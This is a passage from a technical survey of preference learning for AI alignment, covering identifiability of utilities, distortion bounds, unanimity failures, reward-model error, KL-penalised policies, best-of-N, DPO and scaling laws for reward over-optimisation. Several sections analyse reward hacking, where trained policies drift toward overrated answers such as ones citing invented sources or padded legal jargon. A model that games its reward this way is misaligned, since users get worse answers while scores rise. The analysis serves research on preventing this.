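Each pair of options supplies one number, the ratio in the formula, so n options supply n(n − 1)/2 ratios. The unknowns are the standard deviations, one per pair, and n − 1 differences between means. Fixing the unit removes one unknown, which leaves n − 2 more unknowns than ratios. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce exactly the same pairwise shares.

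Asking people to choose the best of three options supplies the missing information. Suppose A, B and C have the same average utility, and people split 50–50 on every pair. If tastes for the three are unrelated and equally varied, each comes first a third of the time. If people who like A nearly always like B about as much, C comes first half the time, and A and B share the rest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the rankings of three options determine all the means and covariances of the utilities, apart from the unit and anything that raises a person's utility for every option equally.

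They also give an algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance to within ε from a number of three-way rankings of order

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of any three options. No method can improve on n²/ε², but the dependence on γ makes the bound useless for planning. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor 1/γ²⁴ is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

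In one experiment, models predicted a simulated person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the options had equal averages but strongly correlated tastes, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the ordinary model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The gain nearly vanished on real ratings of films and jokes and real rankings of sushi. The new model's median accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary model's on every dataset except one sushi dataset, where it rose from 66% to 68%.

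Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the ordinary model picked fatty tuna and tuna, two popular options that appeal to the same people. The correlated model picked tuna and sea urchin, which gave more people their favourite.

### How much average utility can be lost?

No method can always find the option with the highest average utility, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility of what the method chooses. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has logistic noise of the same scale, 1/β, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

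If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$k = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. In the worst case, a small minority values one option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers everything else to that option. The group sizes make every pair split 50–50, so the best option looks like all the others.

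The von Neumann winner from the previous section, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, achieves this limit. The proof traps the logistic curve between two linear functions:

$$\beta\,[\ell u(x) - L u(y)] \ \le\ \sigma\big(\beta[u(x)-u(y)]\big) - \tfrac12 \ \le\ \beta\,[L u(x) - \ell u(y)],$$

with L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Averaging a linear function over people leaves only average utilities. The von Neumann winner wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so the upper bound gives 0 ≤ L · (its average utility) − ℓ · (the best average utility). The ratio is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals k.

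For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of k². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove a bound of 2k, which is lower when β is above about 3.8.

| β | Better option chosen when utilities are 1 and 0 | Von Neumann winner (k) | Borda, 2025 bound (k²) | Borda, 2026 bound (2k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
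| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

All these guarantees weaken as people become more accurate, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. If people make no mistakes, the Borda count has no finite guarantee.

The Borda bounds also assume that the system is free to produce the top-scoring option. Developers usually keep the policy close to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially in β. In an example with β = 10, nearly everybody values three options X, Y and Z at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in a thousand values them at 0, 1 and 0. X is worth about a hundred times as much as Y on average, but Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, because of that one person in a thousand. If Z appears 2,000 times as often as X or Y in the comparisons,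 Y gets a higher score than X. This hardly matters if the system can produce Z, but if the starting model almost never produces Z, training moves the system towards Y.

The guarantee of k also holds for a version of the von Neumann winner restricted to policies close to the starting model. The exponential example relies on a large mismatch between the distribution of answers people compared and the distribution the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match.

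### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each option has its own score, the pooled fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone ranks Q above P, then each person also ranks Q above every option they rank below P, so Q has the higher Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the pooled fit can violate unanimity when the score is a weighted sum of features, even if every annotator's utility is also such a sum.

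Suppose two thirds of annotators care only about how detailed an answer is, and the rest care only about how plainly it is written. They compare every pair from a set of four answers equally often and make no mistakes.

| Answer | Detail | Plainness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| R | 1 | −6 | 0.45 |
| S | 6 | −14 | 0.87 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks P higher. The groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs largely determine the fit. The majority ranks S above R above P, and a negative weight on plainness reproduces this order. But that weight alone would make the utility gap between S and P more than twice the gap between R and P, which is too large for a two-to-one split. A small negative weight on detail reduces the gap between S and P. The best weights are −0.050 for detail and −0.084 for plainness.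 Q scores higher than P on both detail and plainness, so both weights lower its utility relative to P's.

The theorem covers a wide range of convex loss functions besides Bradley–Terry. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that similar failures can occur with more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. For linear rewards, it shows that unanimity holds under an idealised condition in which the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

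These are constructed cases, and none of the results measures how often the failure occurs in real data. Thousands of annotators also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because one answer can easily be better than another by every principle.

### What other methods need to know

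Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. It learns a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ̂ and a standard deviation σ̂, and the predicted share is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(D/S), \qquad \text{where } D = \hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_b \ \text{ and } \ S^2 = \hat\sigma_a^2 + \hat\sigma_b^2.$$

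This is Thurstone's model with unequal spreads, and it assumes that tastes for different answers are unrelated. A second version learns a probability for each of ten utility levels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful answer for some prompts and the less harmful answer for others. The prompts revealed which standard the annotators had used, so the researchers had a language model relabel half the data by the other standard. They then measured how often each reward model rated a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

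| Model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse than the standard one when they ranked answers by mean score. The improvement came from ranking answers by a very low percentile, which penalises any answer that does badly by one of the two standards. This cautious rule may be good for safety, but it doesn't maximise average utility. The method is most useful for finding answers that people disagree about.

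To estimate averages, developers need to know which answers came from the same person. In the two populations that split 50–50, two independent answers per person to the same question would not show which option has the higher average, but three would. All three answers favour A for 27% of people in the population whose average favours B, and for 33% in the other. This works only if the noise in people's answers has the same distribution for everyone and the developer knows that distribution.

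Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. If every type of user labels every pair, the correct policy can be learned, but any method that learns it without a reward model can use only the pairs on which all types agree. They conclude that using the data efficiently requires a separate reward model for each person or type, which takes more compute and storage.

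Explicit voting rules can be applied without knowing who made each comparison, provided that the data cover all the relevant pairs. The von Neumann winner can be computed from the share of votes in each pair. Ge, Halpern and colleagues propose a rule for linear rewards that uses only the majority's choice in each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

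Rules based on majorities don't take into account how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the patient example, when nobody makes mistakes, these rules choose A however much the 40% would lose.

### The exchange rate between people

Averaging utility across people assumes that one person's unit of utility is equal to another's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because it leaves each person's unit arbitrary. In the patient example, dividing the utilities of the 40% by 20 changes none of their preferences between gambles. But it reduces B's advantage in utility for them from 10 to 0.5, and the average then favours A by 0.4.

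Models with a common noise scale assume an exchange rate between people's utilities. If two people choose B over A equally often, the model treats their preferences as equally strong. Developers make the same assumption when they average scores from per-person reward models, because each score is a utility divided by that person's noise scale. The average therefore gives more weight to a careful annotator than to a careless one with the same preferences.

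Another convention sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. If A and B are the only options, each person's utilities for them differ by 1, so A, the majority's choice, has the higher average. Adding an option that some people find much worse than both would shrink the gap between those people's utilities for A and B, which could change the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which the strength of people's preferences should count. A chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out information about grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. They also warn that giving extra weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers have to decide how much weight those preferences should get, because they cannot determine it from comparisons.

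## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

Even if developers have decided whose preferences count, a reward model that predicts those preferences well on average can still produce a bad policy. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it overrates. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer that is rare in the training comparisons, its average error on them hardly changes, but the trained policy may give that kind of answer every time.

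### One overrated answer

The user in the running example values A (a correct answer), B ("I don't know") and C (a wrong answer) at 3, 1 and 0, and chooses with logistic noise of scale 1. A fourth answer, E, is wrong and cites an invented source, and is also worth 0 to the user. The developers collect 10,000 comparisons, with 3,333 for each pair among A, B and C, and one between E and B.

The user picks E in that comparison with probability σ(−1) = 27%. If this happens, E has won its only comparison, so a higher score always fits the data better, and E gets the highest score the developers allow, say 5. Ignoring small errors in the other scores, the model is off by 5 on one comparison and right on the rest, so its root-mean-square error in log-odds is only 5/√10,000 = 0.05. But a policy that maximises the score always gives E, so the user gets 0 instead of 3. If the developers collect a million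 comparisons and still only one includes E, the error falls to 0.005 but the loss stays at 3.

If the user had picked B instead, E would have scored lowest, and the policy would have chosen A. Overrating and underrating E don't cancel out, because training moves the policy toward overrated answers and away from underrated ones.

A short calculation shows what would prevent this. Let D(y) be the share of answers in the training comparisons that are y, π̂ the policy with the highest average fitted score r̂, and π\* the policy with the highest average utility u, measured on the same scale as the scores. The fitted scores rate π̂ at least as highly as π\*, so the user can lose only what the scores take away from π\* or wrongly add to π̂. Hence

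$$\text{loss} \ \le\ \left(\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{D(y)} + \max_y \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{D(y)}\right) \sum_y D(y)\,|\hat r(y)-u(y)|.$$

The sum is the average error on the training answers. In the example, it is 0.00025 because E is only one answer in 20,000. But the policy gives E 20,000 times as often as E appears in the data, so the bound on the loss is about 5.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for sequential decisions, a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a low loss. For any fixed error, however, some realistic data distributions allow a large loss, which they call an error-regret mismatch. The more rarely the data include the answers that the policy might move to, the lower the error must be. A chatbot can produce so many different answers that most never appear in any comparison, so the guarantee is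 of little use unless the reward model generalises reliably.

### Maximising a lower bound

One remedy is to choose the answer whose utility is highest in the worst plausible case. In the example, the developers can be 95% confident that E's utility is at least −1.9, because with any lower utility E would have had less than a 5% chance of beating B. The same calculation for A, which appears in thousands of comparisons, gives a lower bound of about 2.9, so a policy that maximises the lower bound picks A.

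Zhu and colleagues prove that this works for linear reward models. They consider all weights close enough to the maximum-likelihood fit to be plausible, and rate each policy by its lowest average score under any of them. If the true weights are in this set, no policy's rating exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest rating, so it is truly worth at least as much as the rating of the best policy. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its own rating. Uncertainty about every other policy drops out. With probability at least 1 − δ,

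$$\text{loss} \ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\ \cdot\ \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^*-v)\big\|.$$

The square root is the earlier estimation bound for n comparisons and d features. The other factor measures coverage. In it, φ\* is the average feature vector of the best policy's answers, v is any fixed reference point (such as the features of a common answer), and Σ is the matrix from that bound. With C as the reference point, this factor is about 1.4 for A and 100 for E.

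The coverage condition is that this factor stays bounded as n grows. It requires good coverage of only the best policy, whereas a developer who maximises the fitted score needs good coverage of everything the policy might choose. If the best answer is rare in the data, the cautious policy may miss it but will still do nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the order of Λ√(d/n) on all problems whose coverage factor is at most Λ.

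Their counterexample for the ordinary method has four answers and two features. The first feature lowers utility by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1, so the best answer has only the second. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between the answer with both features and the answer with only the first. The last is between the answer with only the first feature and the answer with neither. The answer with the first feature is worse, but it wins this comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, so the policy picks an answer with that feature and gets about 1 less utility than the best answer would give. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any n, and for large n it is close to 0.27. The lower-bound policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n. The best answer never appears in the data, but its coverage is good because nearly every comparison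 measures the second feature, which is the only one it has.

The set of plausible weights for a neural network is too complicated to search exactly. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. They suggest approximations and argue that their results help justify the usual practice of penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model.

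### The penalised policy

Let π₀ be the starting policy, also called the reference policy. Training in RLHF usually maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀ and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

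Solving for the score gives r̂(y) = β ln[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_β. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the optimum. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score.

Suppose the starting model gives E once in 10,000 answers and otherwise gives A, B and C equally often. The fitted scores of 3, 1, 0 and 5 then give the following optimal policies.

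| Penalty weight β | Share of answers that are E | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.99 | 2.91 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 3.94 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 4.74 | 0.39 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but the user's utility peaks and then collapses. This pattern is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. It doesn't happen with every imperfect reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the answers keep the same ranking.

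The right β also depends on the unit of the scores. The fitted score is u/s plus a constant, where s is the noise scale, so the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(u/(sβ)), and halving s has the same effect as halving β. For example, three users might all value answers A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, but have noise scales of 0.5, 1 and 3. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 1, training on each user's choices separately raises the share of A from a third to 98%, 84% and 53%, even though the users rank every lottery the same way and differ only in how consistently they choose. For the same reason, a single β moves the policy further on topics where people choose more consistently, even when the stakes are the same.

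The penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as true utility plus an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how rare large errors are under the starting policy. Suppose that for every large t, there is an answer that the starting policy gives with probability 1/t² and that the reward model overrates by t. A new policy can give this answer with probability 1/√t and otherwise behave as before. For t = 10,000, it gives the answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 100, and its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.13. As t grows, the score rises without limit and the divergence shrinks to zero, while the user gains nothing. If large errors are exponentially rare and independent of true utility, the penalised policy improves on the starting one. Capping the scores rules out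 enormous errors, but the policy in the table still failed at low β with scores capped at 5.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. With the four answers above and N = 10, the returned answer is worth 2.96 to the user on average, because A is nearly always among the ten and E almost never is. With N = 10,000, E appears 63% of the time and is returned whenever it appears, so the average falls to 1.10.

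*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures the reward model's accuracy by its squared error on answers from the starting model. If the root-mean-square error is ε, the loss can grow in proportion to ε√N. Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is the wrong measure here, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins. They use the pairwise error instead, which is how often the fitted and true rewards disagree about two answers drawn from the starting model, with a tie in only one of them counting half. They also judge the result by its win rate against the starting model. If the pairwise error is ε, best-of-N falls short of any other policy π\* in win rate by at most the order of

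$$N\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon \;+\; \sum_y \max\{\pi^*(y)-M\pi_0(y),\,0\}, \qquad M=\frac{N}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as common, which can multiply disagreements by N. The second term measures how often π\* gives answers that N samples are unlikely to include. If π\* always gives A, which makes up a third of the starting model's answers, this term is zero once M reaches 3.

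Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N guarantees the smallest shortfall that any method of sampling and scoring answers can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. They also propose a variant that is safe for large N. It returns a random answer from the top 1/M of the N samples, with M fixed in advance. In the example, choosing from the top tenth returns E about 0.1% of the time, however many answers the system generates.

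These guarantees don't extend to expected utility, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Suppose E contains dangerous advice and is worth −1,000 to the user. Best-of-10 returns E about one time in a thousand. This lowers the user's average utility by one unit but the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would miss this rare disaster.

Both analyses start from a reward model of known accuracy. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead study when the reward can be learned from scratch. They assume that every answer is either good or bad, and that the starting model gives a good one with probability at least γ. Each training example labels k answers to a prompt as good or bad, which gives more information than a single comparison. For a new prompt, the system must pick a good answer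 from k candidates. With γ = 1/3, 14 candidates are enough to include a good answer 99% of the time.

Whether the system can learn to find a good answer depends on the alignment dimension of the class of possible rewards. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class contains every way of labelling one answer in each pair good and the other bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the class is learnable if and only if this number is finite. Their method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates. The alignment dimension resembles the VC dimension but ignores distinctions that don't affect the choice. For example, if every reward in the class rates all answers to a prompt equally, the alignment dimension is 0, even if the class has an infinite VC dimension. The theorem doesn't cover answers that differ in degree, so it doesn't help the system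 choose between "I don't know" and a guess that might be wrong.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids fitting separate scores by using the formula for the penalised optimum in reverse. The difference between two scores equals

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_0(y')},$$

because the constant β ln Z cancels. Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the policy itself.

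DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about people's mistakes as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and rare comparisons can distort its results too. If E wins its only comparison with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the policy makes E more common relative to B. A policy with a separate probability for each answer would eventually always give E, whatever the value of β. Stopping training early or limiting the policy's parameters prevents this, just as a cap limits a reward model's scores.

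Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the reward is linear in d_R features and the logarithm of the policy's probabilities is linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that training finds the exact optimum and that the data cover the relevant features well. Apart from the cost of the penalty itself, which is proportional to β for both methods, the loss is of order

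$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

In this analysis, RLHF can make β very small, but DPO cannot, because β appears in the denominator of its error. DPO does best with β of order √(d_P/n), which makes its total loss the same order. Which method has the advantage then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. With 100,000 comparisons, a reward with 1,000 features and a policy with a million, the square root is 0.1 for the reward and 3.2 for the policy. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 3.2 guarantees nothing. If the two dimensions are equal, neither method has a clear advantage.

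Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no linear model can represent. RLHF then has an extra error that more data cannot remove. For DPO, they report an extra term equal to β times the divergence between the best policy in the family and the ideal penalised policy, and argue that developers can shrink it by lowering β. This works only if the divergence stays bounded as β falls, which it may not. By the calculation in the previous subsection, the extra term equals the best policy's shortfall on the penalised objective. As β approaches zero, the term approaches that policy's shortfall in true reward. So if the family contains no nearly optimal policy, DPO also has an error that more data cannot remove.

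### What happens in experiments

Observing over-optimisation requires a true reward to compare with the learned one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As optimisation against them continued, the gold score first rose roughly like the square root of the KL divergence and then fell.

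Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from one normal distribution. If a policy stays within a divergence of K from the starting policy and uses M comparisons, its gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

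$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by just 37%.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They applied best-of-N to new prompts and recorded the highest gold score for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so these data don't show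 which of the two logarithmic forms is correct. The fits remained good when simulated Bradley–Terry noise changed a third of the labels.

The theory explains why the peak rises so slowly, but not why the gold score falls after it. Aouad and colleagues' theoretical results assume an ideal learned reward, equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Under any policy, this score equals the true reward on average, so optimising it further never lowers the average true reward. With a normal prior on E's utility that has the same mean and spread as the utilities of A, B and C, such a model would give E a score of about 1.9 after its single win, well below A, instead of 5. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit doesn't make this correction, and neural networks only approximate it.

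The same pattern appears with rewards that don't come from pairwise comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and tested them on different questions with an independent score. In a medical task, both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training score had reached 72% and the independent score had fallen to about 28%. In a science task, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

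*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse result for legal reasoning. The training reward rose, but the share of correct answers on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. Accuracy on a smaller test had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. If that number measured the divergence over whole answers, accuracy could have differed from the starting model's by at most about 6 percentage points. The logged number may instead be an average per token, which would greatly understate how far the policy has moved. Developers who use divergence as a safety limit need to know which they are measuring.

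### Asking about the new answers

A more direct remedy, suggested by the theory, is to collect comparisons of the answers the policy has started to give. In the running example, a few comparisons between E and A would be enough, because the user picks A 95% of the time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

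Wang and colleagues give a version of this method with a guarantee. It keeps a list of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. To score a new output during training, the method checks whether these functions give it nearly the same score. If they do, it uses that score. Otherwise, people compare the output with a fixed reference output, and the method removes the functions that don't fit the result. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the possible reward functions are, and doesn't grow with the number of outputs that training generates.

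This guarantee requires a known link function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only that the link is one of two candidates, the best policy may be impossible to identify. The two links can imply different spacings between utilities, so whether the system should guess or say "I don't know" can depend on which link is right.
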